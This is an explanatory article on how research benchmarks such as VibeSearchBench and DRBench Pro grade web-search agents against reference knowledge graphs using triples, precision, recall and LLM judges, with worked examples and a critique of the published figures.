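# Reference knowledge graphs for grading web-search agents, and LLM judges that check the triples

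## Reference graphs, triples and how they are scored

A reference graph is a list of facts that the makers of a test treat as the right answer to a research task. Each fact consists of two things and the relation between them. Several recent benchmarks for AI systems that search the web compare what a system found with a reference graph, using a language model to decide which of the graph's facts the system found. This method is a middle ground between two simpler ones, checking a single short answer and asking a grader for an overall opinion of a long report.

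### What a deep research agent does

The systems under test are deep research agents, which are language models that search the web in many steps and combine what they find into an answer or a report. OpenAI, Google and Perplexity all offer one. A survey of the field, *Deep Research* (2025), divides the work into planning, developing questions, exploring the web and writing the report. *Benchmarking and Error Analysis of Deep Search and Deep Research LLM Agents* (Yu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) reduces what an agent does to three actions. The agent can send a query to a search engine, which returns a ranked list of titles, addresses and snippets. It can fetch one of those addresses and read the page, or it can stop. The agent adds every result to a running history, which the model uses to choose its next action. Once it stops, it writes its answer from the evidence it has collected.

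The easiest way to test a web-search agent is to ask for one short answer. OpenAI's BrowseComp (2025) does this with 1,266 questions that are hard to solve but have short answers that are easy to verify (*Improving and Evaluating Open Deep Research Agents*, 2025). Under the official protocol, which *AgentFugue* (2026) follows, a language model grades each question with one comparison between the agent's final answer and the stored one.

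Much of what people want from research doesn't fit a question with one answer. *DeepSearchQA* (Gupta, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a request for all clinical trials of mRNA vaccines that began in 2024. The agent has to collect items from many pages, notice when two names refer to the same trial, and judge when the list is complete. Single-answer questions hardly test these skills.

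A short answer may also come from memory. According to *LiveBrowseComp* (2026), MiniMax M2.5 answered 44.5% of BrowseComp questions correctly in at least one of four attempts with all search tools removed, and the weakest model in that comparison answered 20.4%. A longer reference does not prevent this by itself. For example, one task in *VibeSearchBench* (2026), a benchmark from the Chinese company Xiaohongshu and UniPat AI, concerns the history of calculus, which any large model already knows a good deal about. But unlike a single correct answer, a reference with hundreds of facts at least shows how much of a subject the agent covered.

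### Triples and graphs

A triple is one fact made up of a head, a relation and a tail. *TRIAGE* (2026) repeats the usual definition of a knowledge graph as a set of such facts drawn as directed, labelled edges. "Directed" means that the order matters, so "studio uses engine" is a different triple from "engine uses studio".

In another VibeSearchBench task, a user wants a new video game and adds conditions one by one: a 2025 release, no in-app purchases, a game engine that the studio licensed from another company. The reference graph for this task has 229 triples. Six of them look like this:

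```
Kingdom Come: Deliverance II
  |-- Steam Original Price --> $59.99
  |-- Min GPU --> GTX 1060
  |                 |-- designed by --> Nvidia
  |-- Developed by --> Warhorse Studios
                         |-- Uses Engine --> CryEngine V

|-- Engine Licensing Type --> Third-party Licensed
```

The tail of one triple is often the head of the next, so the triples form a graph. The path through the studio and its engine connects the game to the user's condition about engines, which no single triple does.

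Whoever wrote the graph chose the relation names in the drawing. Such a graph is schema-free, meaning it has no fixed list of allowed relation names or entity types. The game task uses 14 relation names, while the calculus task uses 112 for 349 triples. *GenRES* (Jiang, Lin and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the effect with a sentence about Marie Curie winning a Nobel Prize for work on radioactivity with her husband Pierre. A model that has to pick a relation between the two people from a fixed list returns "spouse". A model without a list returns seven triples, including (Marie Curie, is married to, Pierre), (Pierre, is husband of, Marie Curie) and (Marie Curie, worked with, Pierre). All of these are reasonable. *Are Large Language Models Effective Knowledge Graph Constructors?* (Chen, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) concludes more generally that without a schema there is no single correct graph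 for a given text.

The reference graph, which many papers call the ground-truth knowledge graph, is hidden from the agent. The triples extracted from the agent's answer make up the predicted graph, which is scored by comparing it with the reference graph.

### Precision, recall and F1

The standard measures come from information retrieval. Let S be the set of items that the agent submitted and G the reference set. In the notation of Gupta and colleagues:

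- precision = |S ∩ G| / |S|, the share of submitted items that are in the reference
- recall = |S ∩ G| / |G|, the share of reference items that the agent found
- F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), the harmonic mean of the two

Suppose the reference is the six triples above, and an agent submits eight triples, three of which match. Precision is 3/8, or 0.375, recall is 3/6, or 0.5, and F1 is about 0.43. A second agent submits sixty triples and matches all six. Its recall is 1.0, its precision is 0.1, and its F1 is about 0.18. An ordinary average of precision and recall would put the second agent ahead, at 0.55 against 0.44. F1 is their harmonic mean, which stays close to the smaller of the two numbers, so an agent that submits many wrong triples scores low even if it finds every reference triple.

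Precision in this sense measures agreement with the reference, not truth. Jiang and colleagues had a model extract triples freely from a set of newspaper texts. It produced an average of 5.8 triples per text, while human annotators had written down 1.4. Even if the model had matched every human triple, its precision would have been about 24%. Yet an automatic fact-checker found that the text supported 84% of the model's triples.

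### Why exact matching fails

The hard part of computing the intersection (∩) is deciding when two triples are the same. The simplest rule is to compare their strings. All three parts must then match, and *LLM-based Zero-shot Triple Extraction for Automated Ontology Generation from Software Engineering Standards* (2025) points out that an error in any one of them makes the whole triple a miss.

The first obstacle is that the same entity can be written in different ways. In an example from *MINED* (2025), the reference has "Lionel Messi" and the model writes "Messi", so a string test that looks for the full reference answer gives zero. Hand-written rules can catch some of these cases. *Understanding the Effect of Knowledge Graph Extraction Error on Downstream Graph Analyses* (2025) describes a matcher that accepts "Byo" for "Bulawayo" and treats two long names as a match when one contains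 the other. This was workable because the study had only one relation, club membership.

Matching rules stop working when a model can choose its own relation names. Jiang and colleagues tested free extraction on the newspaper texts, and it scored an F1 of 0.0 by exact matching, although the fact-checker found 84% of the same output supported. The same model scored 27.5 when it was given a pair of entities and only had to choose their relation from a list.

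Some facts also take one triple in one graph and two in another. The reference for the game task contains a triple with the art department of Bethesda Game Studios as its head, "Nominated in 2024" as its relation and an art direction prize at the D.I.C.E. Awards as its tail. An agent might write one triple for the nomination and another for its year. Neither would equal the reference triple, though together they would contain all its information.

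Scoring the same output both ways shows most clearly how much this matters in practice. In *Knowledge Extraction on Semi-Structured Content*, Sun, Huang and colleagues (2025) had models extract triples from cleaned-up web pages. They compared the triples with human annotations twice, once by exact match (ignoring capitals, spacing and punctuation) and once by having a language model decide whether two triples mean the same thing.

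| Model and setting | F1, exact match | F1, language model decides |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B, no examples | 10.1 | 61.0 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, two examples from the same website | 79.6 | 90.2 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, three examples from other websites | 45.7 | 69.7 |
| GPT-4o, three examples from other websites | 42.1 | 76.6 |

Two examples from the same website raise Llama's exact-match score by almost 70 points and its score for meaning by 29. Much of the apparent gain probably came from Llama matching the annotators' wording more closely. The last two rows show a more serious problem with exact matching, which ranks Llama above GPT-4o even though Llama scores lower on meaning. The grader was Llama 3.1 70B, so a bias towards its own output can't explain that lower score.

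Looser string comparison doesn't solve the problem. "Byo" is the same city as "Bulawayo" but shares only three of its eight characters. Any threshold loose enough to match them would also match "GTX 1060" with "GTX 1660", which are different graphics cards whose names differ in one character of eight.

An LLM judge is a language model instructed to grade an answer against a reference or a criterion. In *Beyond Explicit Edges* (2026), the judge receives the question, the reference answer and the prediction, and decides whether the prediction agrees with the reference in meaning. For triples, Sun and colleagues first use a program to measure the spelling distance between every predicted triple and every reference triple and find the best overall one-to-one pairing. The judge then decides whether the two triples in each pair have the same meaning. A one-to-one pairing cannot credit a fact that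 the agent split across two triples, so VibeSearchBench lets its judge count a reference triple as covered when several predicted triples together express it.

String rules are cheaper and more deterministic than an LLM judge, as Sun and colleagues acknowledge. The judge's verdicts can also be wrong or inconsistent, so they need checking.

### Content units before graphs

Grading a text by the pieces of content in it predates web agents. In *Evaluating Content Selection in Human- or Machine-Generated Summaries*, Passonneau and Nenkova (2003) scored summaries against a weighted inventory of content units, which they called a pyramid. The method became widely known through their 2004 paper. The inventory comes from several human summaries of the same material, and a unit has more weight if more of the human writers included it. The weights are therefore empirical, as Nenkova, Passonneau and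 McKeown put it in *The Pyramid Method*.

FActScore (Min and colleagues, 2023) breaks a generated text into single claims and checks each one against a source. This gives a kind of precision, whereas the pyramid gives a kind of recall. Huang, Yan and colleagues (2026) object in *DRBench Pro* that such checks can catch an unsupported statement but cannot penalise an omission. The objection is serious for research reports, because a short report that makes only safe claims would pass easily.

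Both methods treat the units as independent, whereas a graph also records how they are linked. Suppose a reference has three branches, each a chain of three linked facts. One report gives the first fact of every branch, and another follows only one branch to its end. Each report covers three of the nine facts, so a plain count gives them the same score. DRBench Pro keeps the position of every fact in a tree so that it can score breadth and depth separately. VibeSearchBench uses the structure less. Its recall is a plain count over the triples, and the links matter mainly during matching, when the judge may follow them through the predicted graph to derive a reference triple that the agent didn't write out.

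### The four steps

Every benchmark of this kind has to build a reference, turn the agent's answer into units that can be compared with the reference, match those units to it, and validate the matcher.

People or programs can build the reference graph. Domain experts wrote the graphs in VibeSearchBench, whereas a program and a language model derived those in DRBench Pro from Wikipedia. Errors in the reference carry through to the score. Chen and colleagues cite a dataset in which a sentence introduces Muhammed Ikram as a footballer from Pakistan who plays for the national side, and the reference triple is (Muhammed Ikram, place of birth, Pakistan). The sentence doesn't give his birthplace, so a careful model leaves the triple out and loses recall. Even a good judge can't correct this if it only compares the two graphs.

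Benchmarks differ in whether the agent must divide its own answer into triples. In VibeSearchBench, the agent lists its triples at the end of the conversation and gets no credit for a fact it found but didn't list. DRBench Pro leaves the report as prose and converts each edge of the reference graph into a rubric, a single criterion that the judge applies to the report. When an agent does list triples, how finely it splits them can also affect its precision. Chen and colleagues, for example, split "perinatal, child, and family variables" into three entities. An agent that does the same submits three triples where another submits one, which increases the denominator of its precision.

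A benchmark can match triples by comparing strings or by using an LLM judge, and it can pair them one-to-one or allow them to be combined freely. If it uses a judge, it must also set how many triples the judge sees at once. VibeSearchBench's reference graphs average 298 triples, and its judge checks them in batches.

People validate the matcher by comparing its grades with human grades on a sample. Sun and colleagues did this for 150 pairs of triples and found 95% agreement. Before using a judge to rate triples against their source text, Chen and colleagues compared four models with five domain experts on 249 triples. GPT-4.1 did best, with 81% exact agreement, ahead of the newer GPT-5.4, so it seems unsafe to assume the latest model is the best judge. Raw agreement can be misleading. If an agent missed nine in ten reference triples, a judge that always answered "not covered" would agree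 with a perfect human grader 90% of the time, which is why some studies report Cohen's kappa or macro-F1 instead.

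## VibeSearchBench: how triples are extracted, matched and scored

*VibeSearchBench* has 200 tasks in two subsets, Pro for professional research and Daily for everyday questions, and experts wrote a reference graph for each task. In a test run, a language model plays the user. It follows a script of numbered stages and reveals one wish at a time, some only when the agent asks about them. The agent, which doesn't see the script or the reference graph, searches, replies and asks questions, usually over 13 to 20 user messages. It then receives a final instruction to write down its findings as triples. These triples form the predicted graph, and the score depends only on them.

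### The agent extracts its own triples

The list has to be in JSON, a text format that programs can read:

```
[{"head": "Commercium Epistolicum", "relation": "published in", "tail": "1713"}, ...]
```

The *Commercium Epistolicum*, which comes up in the calculus task, is the Royal Society's report on the quarrel between Newton and Leibniz over who invented calculus.

The agent may not call any tools at this stage, so it can't look up anything it has lost track of. It is instructed to review every turn and include results that a later turn filtered out. If a user first asks for the top 20 beauty brands by sales on TikTok and then asks which of them have female spokespersons, the graph must contain all 20 brands with their sales information, not only those that passed the second filter. Each triple should hold one fact. The agent should avoid "Yes" and "No" as entities, leave out anything it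 didn't find during its research, and include only what the user asked for.

It is hard to be exhaustive and stick to the user's requests at the same time. In the video game task, the user first asks for good new games, then says in the next message that they must be 2025 releases. An agent might suggest ten games in its first reply, half of them older. According to the instruction, all ten belong in the graph. But the experts who wrote the reference couldn't know which older games an agent would suggest, so the triples for those games probably match nothing and lower the agent's precision.

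There are two reasons to have the agent extract the triples: a separate program might misread a long conversation, and the benchmark's designers regard building a structured graph as one of the abilities under test. The drawback is that the agent, after doing its research, has to convert hundreds of facts into a format that only the grader needs. The users in the benchmark want advice on subjects such as games or the history of calculus, and the script forbids the simulated user to ask for triples.

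In *VibeLifeBench* (2026), a later benchmark by Xiaohongshu and Evolvent AI, agents manage things like family trips and rental disputes over several simulated weeks. Programs check the bookings, calendar entries, files and messages an agent leaves behind, rather than relying on its own account of what it did. This works because the designers run the simulated world and know what state it should end up in. A search agent leaves no such record of what it has learned, only its messages and the pages it opened.

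### When a reference triple counts as covered

An LLM judge goes through the reference triples in batches and decides whether the predicted graph contains the information in each one. Any of four conditions is enough:

1. **Direct match.** One predicted triple expresses the same information. (Warhorse Studios, game engine, CryEngine V) covers (Warhorse Studios, Uses Engine, CryEngine V).
2. **Subsumption.** One predicted triple contains the reference fact and something more. (Bonaventura Cavalieri, proposed in 1635, Method of Indivisibles) covers the same triple without the year.
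3. **Joint coverage.** Several predicted triples contain the information between them, as when an agent lists the D.I.C.E. nomination and its year separately.
4. **Composition.** Several predicted triples form a chain from which the reference triple follows. If the dispute over calculus was investigated by a Royal Society committee, and that committee issued the *Commercium Epistolicum*, then the report was the official investigation of the dispute.

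Composition requires every link in the chain to be in the predicted graph already. This rule is meant to stop the judge from filling a gap with its own knowledge, but it isn't always clear when the judge is doing so. The game reference contains the triple (CryEngine V, Engine Licensing Type, Third-party Licensed). Suppose an agent writes that Warhorse Studios uses CryEngine and that another company, Crytek, developed the engine. Most people would conclude that Warhorse licensed it. A strict judge could reject the match because neither triple mentions a licence, while a lenient one would accept the chain.

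All four conditions apply in one direction, from the predicted graph to the reference. A predicted triple may be more specific than the reference, but not vaguer. For example, a predicted date of "early eighteenth century" doesn't match a reference date of 1713.

### Precision by supporting triples

Whenever the judge marks a reference triple as covered, it also records which predicted triples it relied on. These are the supporting triples. Recall and precision for a task are then:

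- triple recall = covered reference triples / all reference triples
- triple precision = supporting triples / all predicted triples

F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall. Their numerators can differ, unlike in the standard formulas, because one reference triple may need several predicted triples to cover it, and one predicted triple may help to cover several reference triples.

This example treats five real triples from the calculus graph as the whole reference and eight invented triples as an agent's submission.

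| Reference triple | Supporting triples | Covered? |
|---|---|---|
| (Bonaventura Cavalieri, proposed, Method of Indivisibles) | (Method of Indivisibles, introduced by, Cavalieri) | Yes |
| (Newton–Leibniz Priority Dispute, official_investigation, Commercium Epistolicum) | (priority dispute, investigated by, Royal Society committee); (Royal Society committee, issued, Commercium Epistolicum) | Yes |
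| (Commercium Epistolicum, publication_year, 1713) | (Commercium Epistolicum, published in, 1713) | Yes |
| (Newton–Leibniz Priority Dispute, accuser, Nicolas Fatio de Duillier) | None | No |
| (Method of Fluxions, publication_year, 1671) | None | No |

In its other four triples, the agent states that Newton was president of the Royal Society, that he studied at Trinity College, that Leibniz was born in Leipzig, and that the *Method of Fluxions* came out in 1736.

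Three of the five reference triples are covered, so recall is 0.60. Four of the eight predicted triples are supporting, so precision is 0.50. F1 is 2 × 0.50 × 0.60 / 1.10, or about 0.55.

Now suppose the agent adds eight true triples giving the birth and death years of Newton, Leibniz, Cavalieri and Jacob Bernoulli. The user didn't ask for them, and none is in the reference. Recall stays at 0.60, but precision falls to 4/16, or 0.25, and F1 falls to 0.35. If the agent had instead left out the four triples that supported nothing, its precision would have been 1.0 and its F1 0.75, even though it reports the same relevant facts in all three cases.

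Precision here therefore measures relevance to the reference, so an invented fact and a true but unrequested one lower it equally. A worse problem arises when the reference is wrong, as it is about the publication year of the *Method of Fluxions*. Newton finished the book in 1671, but it was only published in 1736, after his death. An agent that gives the right year is penalized twice, because its triple counts against precision and the reference triple stays uncovered.

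Precision also depends on how finely the agent splits its facts. In the example, the agent used two triples for the official investigation, and both counted as supporting. Had it put the same information into one triple, precision would have been 3/7, or 0.43, instead of 0.50. Splitting a fact raises precision if the fact matches the reference and lowers it otherwise. Precision depends, too, on how thoroughly the judge lists its evidence. If an agent writes the same fact twice in different words, the judge might name both triples as support or only one. The human check of the judge compared verdicts on whether reference triples were covered, which tests recall more directly than precision.

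### Results

VibeSearchBench tests seven models, with three runs each in two agent frameworks, ReAct and OpenClaw. ReAct is a simple loop of reasoning and tool calls. OpenClaw is a personal-assistant program that can also give a model a long-term memory and helper agents. The table gives averages over the Pro and Daily subsets.

| Model | Precision, OpenClaw | Recall, OpenClaw | F1, OpenClaw | F1, ReAct |
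|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 26.9 | 37.0 | 30.3 | 27.9 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 25.4 | 33.3 | 27.6 | 27.0 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 28.2 | 26.6 | 26.2 | 26.1 |
| Seed2.0 Pro | 28.5 | 24.8 | 25.2 | 23.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 34.4 | 20.2 | 23.6 | 23.5 |
| Qwen3.5-397B-A17B | 23.0 | 25.4 | 23.1 | 22.8 |
| GPT-5.4 | 21.4 | 24.3 | 21.9 | 20.0 |

The F1 values are a little lower than those implied by the precision and recall beside them, as one would expect if F1 is calculated for each task and then averaged.

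Claude Opus 4.6 in OpenClaw had the best F1 score, 30.30. It found 37% of the reference triples, more than any other model, and its precision was about 25%. In ReAct on the Pro subset, Gemini 3.1 Pro had the highest precision of the seven models (40.9) and the lowest recall (16.0). It made about 31 web searches per task there, against 116 for Claude, and produced a short list of triples. It hardly ever opened a page, relying on the snippets in the search results. Its F1 was lower than that of Kimi K2.6, which was less precise but found more of the reference triples.

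Switching from ReAct to OpenClaw made little difference to most models. Claude and Seed2.0 Pro gained 2 points or more, while Kimi, Gemini and Qwen stayed within half a point of their ReAct scores. None of OpenClaw's extra features helped much when tested separately on Kimi and Qwen. Kimi, for example, used a local memory in 76% of tasks, but its F1 changed by less than half a point.

VibeSearchBench also reports the best of the three runs, which is generally 4 to 6 F1 points above the average. The exceptions are DeepSeek in OpenClaw on the Pro subset, where the best result is 7 points above the average, and GPT-5.4 in ReAct on the Daily subset, where the best and average figures are identical on all three measures, which suggests a single run or a copying mistake. Averages over this many tasks shouldn't vary by 5 points from run to run, so "best" probably means the best run for each task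 separately. If so, the variation is mostly within single tasks, and an agent's score on one attempt at a task is a poor guide to its score on the next. The best-run figures would then be higher than a user should expect from running an agent once.

### What the agents left out and what they added

VibeSearchBench uses Kimi's results on the Pro subset to examine which relations agents tend to miss. Coverage was 100% for some factual relations, such as "participating_country" and "restructuring_year", and 0% for some relations that organise a subject, such as "includes_phase" and "case_participated". The paper concludes that models can extract facts but cannot arrange them in a hierarchy.

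In one of the paper's examples, the reference has a triple that connects "Evolution of Industrial Policy" to "Theoretical Foundations of Industrial Policy". A model instead wrote (Industrial Policy, has_theoretical_foundation, Market Failure). The model's triple is correct and arguably more informative, because it names a theory, while the reference only has a heading under which theories might go. To match the reference, the model would have had to divide the subject up as the expert did.

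The contrast between 0% and 100% is weaker evidence than it looks, because the paper lists only eight relations, four from each extreme. Together they account for 225 triples, fewer than an average reference graph contains. The figures show that such failures occur, but not how much of the missing recall these failures explain.

In the other direction, the makers counted which of the agents' relations most often supported nothing:

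| Model | Relation | Triples that supported nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | volume/page | 119 of 120 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | structural innovation | 111 of 112 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | subject | 121 of 125 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | core_contribution | 146 of 154 |
| Kimi K2.6 | pages | 77 of 78 |
| Kimi K2.6 | DOI | 58 of 59 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | appellate_body_judge | 42 of 42 |

It is fair to count page numbers and DOIs (permanent identifiers for publications) as irrelevant when the user didn't ask for a bibliography, though they are probably true, like the birth and death years in the worked example. Gemini's triples about appellate judges are different because, according to the benchmark's makers, Gemini supplied them from memory instead of finding them through search. The makers concede that these triples may be accurate.

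"Core_contribution" is harder to dismiss, because a triple about someone's core contribution would be a natural way to answer part of the calculus task. The user there asks who else contributed to the modern definition of a limit, and what other important contributions the mathematician Joseph Liouville made. VibeSearchBench classes the relation as a subjective assessment with no basis in what the user wanted, but the reference graphs have a relation called "theoretical_contribution", which is one of those that Kimi never covered. The agents may have named the wrong contributions, or good ones that the experts had not written down, or the judge may have been too strict about wording. The published counts don't distinguish between these explanations.

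Seed2.0 Pro scored zero in 28 ReAct runs, more than any other model, mainly because its JSON was malformed, with missing colons or wrong field names. If the count covers all three runs of the 200 tasks, these zeros make up about 5% of the runs. If those runs had matched the average of its others, Seed's F1 would have been about 24.4 instead of 23.2. Retrying the output, or using a parser that tolerated such errors, might have recovered most of that difference without any change to the research.

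### How much of the low score is search?

An agent can miss a reference triple because it never learned that the user wanted the fact, never found it, found it and then lost it, or left it out of the final list. VibeSearchBench combines all of these failures into one number and does not grade the conversations separately from the triples, but its results still allow some rough estimates.

Poor selection of triples can explain only part of the gap. Claude's recall in OpenClaw was 37%, so even if it had submitted only supporting triples, giving it 100% precision, its F1 would have been at most 54. Most of the rest of the gap comes from missing reference facts.

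The organising triples also seem too few to explain the low recall. The calculus graph has 5 main themes and 23 subtopics. If one triple attaches each of them to the heading above it, these account for 28 of the graph's 349 triples, or 8%. An agent that missed them all could still reach a recall of 92%. Their effect may be larger, though, because many other triples have a heading at one end, such as (Precursors of Calculus, precursor_figure, Archimedes). A judge might reject a predicted triple that instead calls Archimedes a precursor of Newton.

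The Daily subset is a partial check, since its graphs are flatter and use fewer relation names. The video game graph, for example, has one layer for each of the user's filters and the same attributes for every game. In ReAct, all seven models had recall 4 to 11 points higher on Daily than on Pro, which fits the idea that hierarchy is part of the problem. But the highest recall on Daily was only 39%, so the agents missed most of the reference even where there was little hierarchy to reproduce.

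The agents probably never found some of the missing facts. Gemini's runs on Daily had a recall of 0.34 when it opened at least one page and 0.22 when it relied on snippets alone. But more searching did not reliably raise scores. GPT-5.4 made 325 searches per Daily task in ReAct and had an F1 of 21.1, while Kimi made 98 and had an F1 of 25.1. With helper agents on the Pro subset, Kimi's tool calls rose from 90 to 163 per task, and its F1 fell by about a point. Qwen more than doubled its tool calls with helpers, and its F1 rose by 1.5 points.

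One reason may be that agents lose what they find. When a conversation becomes too long for the model, the framework replaces the older parts with a summary. The makers call this context compression, and for GPT-5.4 on the Pro subset they report the following:

| Compressions in a run | Runs | Average F1 | Average output tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 22 | 0.248 | 86,000 |
| 1 | 52 | 0.185 | 165,000 |
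| 2 or more | 24 | 0.117 | 272,000 |

(A token is a word or part of a word.) The makers take this as proof that compression destroys information. That is plausible, especially because the agent writes its triples at the very end, when the early results may remain only in a summary. But harder tasks also take more searching, which fills the context, and they would score lower even without compression. The makers raise this possibility when they discuss why runs with more user messages score lower. Rerunning the same tasks with a larger context could separate the effect of compression from that of difficulty.

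Other facts are missing because the agent didn't ask the right question. In the game task, the user wants games from studios that have their own art departments, and those departments must have been recognised at the D.I.C.E. Awards. The simulated user mentions the art departments only if the agent asks about the studio's production teams, and the recognition only if it asks about awards. An agent that asks neither question will probably write nothing about either requirement. Four of the 18 triples in the published sample of this graph concern art departments and awards. In almost every run across the benchmark, the simulated user still had something left to reveal at the end.

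The task's wording can also mislead the agent. At one stage of the game script, the user asks to "filter out 3A and 2A games", meaning games with large and medium budgets. In ordinary English, this means removing them, but the script's next stage begins once the agent has narrowed the list to exactly those games. The reference also keeps *Kingdom Come: Deliverance II*, which it labels as AA. An agent that took the request literally would drop the game and lose the triples about its developer, engine and art department. This could be a translation error, as the benchmark is in Chinese and English. One sentence in one task doesn't show that the benchmark is generally unreliable, but an agent couldn't avoid this loss by searching better or writing a better graph.

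Results from another benchmark, *WideSearch*, are consistent with this. Kimi K2.6 ranks first on LLM Stats' WideSearch leaderboard with 80.8%, while its F1 on VibeSearchBench is about 26. Both benchmarks require an agent to collect many facts from many sources, but WideSearch gives the complete request at the start and specifies the table to fill in. The tasks and scoring rules differ too much for the 55-point gap to measure anything precisely, but it suggests that Kimi can collect facts on a large scale when it knows which ones to collect and how to present them.

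A score of 30 therefore probably doesn't mean that an agent found only 30% of what a user needed. Recall depends on search, memory and asking the user the right questions. Precision depends mostly on what the agent writes down and whether the experts wrote it down too. A fairly simple experiment could separate these better by having one fixed model extract triples from every agent's conversation and having the judge score them alongside the agent's own. If the fixed model's triples scored much higher, the difference would be due to how the agent writes its graph. Another test could give an agent the pages the experts relied on and the full list of the user's wishes, and ask only for the graph.

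### Figures that don't agree

The error analysis has a problem of its own, because some of its figures contradict the main results. It gives the average F1 of ReAct runs with and without context compression, together with the share of runs that had it. Combining these should give roughly the overall F1 for each model. For four of the seven models it does:

| Model | F1 in the main results, ReAct | F1 implied by the error analysis |
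|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 27.9 | 21.8 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 27.0 | 23.9 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 26.1 | 26.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23.5 | 23.1 |
| Seed2.0 Pro | 23.2 | 20.5 |
| Qwen3.5-397B-A17B | 22.8 | 22.9 |
| GPT-5.4 | 20.0 | 19.9 |

Claude scores 6 points lower in the error analysis than in the main results, which would move it from first place to fifth. Its precision on the Pro subset is 13.7 in the error analysis and 28.2 in the main results, a gap too large to come from rounding. When the makers group the Pro runs by number of user messages, Claude's F1 is 20.3 or less in every group. This conflicts with its reported average of 29.8 for the same subset, because an average can't be higher than all of the groups that make it up.

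The error analysis may have used an earlier set of runs, or scores from a different version of the judge. That would explain why VibeSearchBench gives Kimi's figures for "the best model" when it discusses which relations were covered. Kimi ranks first in ReAct in the error analysis, but third in the main results. The number of pages Gemini opened per Pro task also differs, at 0.05 in one place and 1.1 in another. These discrepancies don't directly affect the headline score of 30.30, which comes from OpenClaw, because the error analysis covers only ReAct. But the finding that Claude adds too much irrelevant material may describe runs that were considerably worse than the published ones.

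The judge's exact instructions are also missing. VibeSearchBench describes a prompt with detailed criteria, warnings about common errors and worked examples, but the table it cites for that prompt contains the instruction for extracting triples instead. Without the prompt, readers can't tell how the judge should handle a case like the CryEngine licence, or whether it should list every supporting triple or just enough of them.

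A summary of the project's documentation describes a judge that first matches the entities in the two graphs and then compares the triples. The four conditions for coverage don't include a separate phase for entities. If the judge matches entities first, a mistake there could affect every triple that contains the entity, so it matters which version produced the published scores. The code, which is on GitHub under the MIT licence, might settle this.

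That summary dates from about three weeks after the project appeared on GitHub, and it still gives 30.3 as the best result. All seven models were current in spring 2026, and newer models have since replaced several of them. The scores are therefore a poor guide to what the best agents could do on these tasks by the end of the year.

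## DRBench Pro: a reference graph built automatically from Wikipedia

Zhejiang University and Tencent published DRBench Pro in October 2026. Its reference graphs are about as large as VibeSearchBench's, averaging 306 facts per task, but experts don't have to write them. Its judge reads the agent's report directly instead of a list of triples. The score measures only recall, so including facts that aren't in the graph doesn't lower it.

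### From links to a tree

The pipeline starts from 48 Wikipedia articles, two in each of 24 subject areas. They include "Roguelike" (a genre of video games), "Cray-1", "Lindbergh kidnapping" and "Guru Granth Sahib". Each article is the root of a tree.

A program collects the links in the root article, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 picks the 50 that look most useful for later research tasks. The process repeats for each of those 50 articles, and then for each article picked from them, but Claude now keeps at most five links per article. Every article in the tree is at most three links, or hops, from the root. Each article has a single parent, so only one path leads to it from the root. A tree can have up to 50 + 250 + 1,250 = 1,550 edges, and the average is 1,529.

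No single report could cover all of that, so Claude picks three groups of ten from the root's 50 children, each group meant to form a coherent research subject. A branch is a child and everything below it, and each case consists of the root and the ten branches in one group. With three cases per root, there are 144 cases in total.

Huang and colleagues print part of one case from the roguelike tree, including these articles:

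```
Roguelike
  |-- Rogue
  |     |-- Permadeath
  |     |     |-- Save scumming
  |     |     |-- Tabletop games
  |     |-- Hack
  |     |     |-- Porting
  |     |-- Ken Arnold
  |           |-- Curses
  |-- Beneath Apple Manor
        |-- Procedural generation
              |-- Random seed
```

*Rogue* is the 1980 game that gave the genre its name, and permadeath is the rule that a dead character stays dead.

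Model calls for the 48 trees and 144 cases cost $1,611, or about $11 per case, and choosing the links accounted for 80% of that. Huang and colleagues first built 720 cases and ran three agents on all of them. When they drew random samples of 144 cases, 97% of the sample scores were within two points of the full-set score, so they kept only 144.

### One model writes the question and the criteria

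Claude also writes the research request that the agent receives. Claude sees the titles of all the articles in the case and has to write a paragraph of 100 to 200 words that a thoughtful non-expert might send, without naming any article except the root. In the roguelike case, the user wants to know how the genre formed in the late 1970s and early 1980s, how text-only screens shaped its look, and what it took from tabletop role-playing.

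The task would be easy for an agent if the request contained the titles of the hidden articles. Huang and colleagues checked for such leaks in 24 cases, one per subject area, by comparing each request with the titles of all the hidden articles in its case, 7,385 in total. They found eight leaked titles, none from the first hop, and excluded another 34 matches that involved ordinary words.

The check catches only literal names. One request is about how Horn & Hardart, an American chain of restaurants that served food from vending machines, sponsored entertainment on early radio, and how those programmes helped launch performers who later became famous. The request doesn't name a programme, but an agent that reads it knows to look for one. Some hints of this kind are necessary, because without them the agent would have to guess which ten of the root's 50 directions the case is about.

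Finally, Claude turns every edge into a rubric, which is one statement that a judge can look for in a report. It writes the rubric from summaries of the two articles and the passage that contains the link. For the edge from "Permadeath" to "Save scumming", the report must say that players can get around permadeath by backing up and restoring saved games, and that this counts as cheating. The edge records only that one article links to another, so the rubric adds the relation between them, as a triple would.

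The 144 cases have 44,102 rubrics altogether. 80% of the rubrics are at the third hop and 3% at the first, because each level of a tree has about five times as many articles as the level above.

### Breadth and depth

The judge is Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, whose verdicts agree closely with human ones. It marks each rubric as satisfied, partially satisfied or not satisfied, and only satisfied rubrics count as covered. DRBench Pro calculates breadth and depth from these verdicts and each rubric's place in the tree.

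*DR-Arena* (2026), another automatic benchmark, also builds trees from web pages and uses the terms "depth" and "width". Its depth is the number of search steps a question takes, and its width is the number of pieces of information the question asks for, whereas in DRBench Pro both terms describe the report.

Both scores start at the bottom of the tree. Let x be 1 if the report covers the edge leading into an article, and 0 otherwise. An article with no children has a breadth B and a depth D equal to x. For any other article below the root:

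```
B = β·x + (1 − β)·(average B of the children)
D = α·x + (1 − α)·d·[η + (1 − η)·x]

defaults: β = 0.60, α = 0.25, η = 0.75
```

Here d is a weighted average of the children's depth scores, sorted from highest to lowest. Each weight is the previous one multiplied by a fourth parameter, ρ = 0.50, so the child with the highest score counts most. The square bracket equals 1 when the report covers the edge and 0.75 when it doesn't. A report that covers distant facts but skips the fact that connects them to the root loses a quarter of the credit for them.

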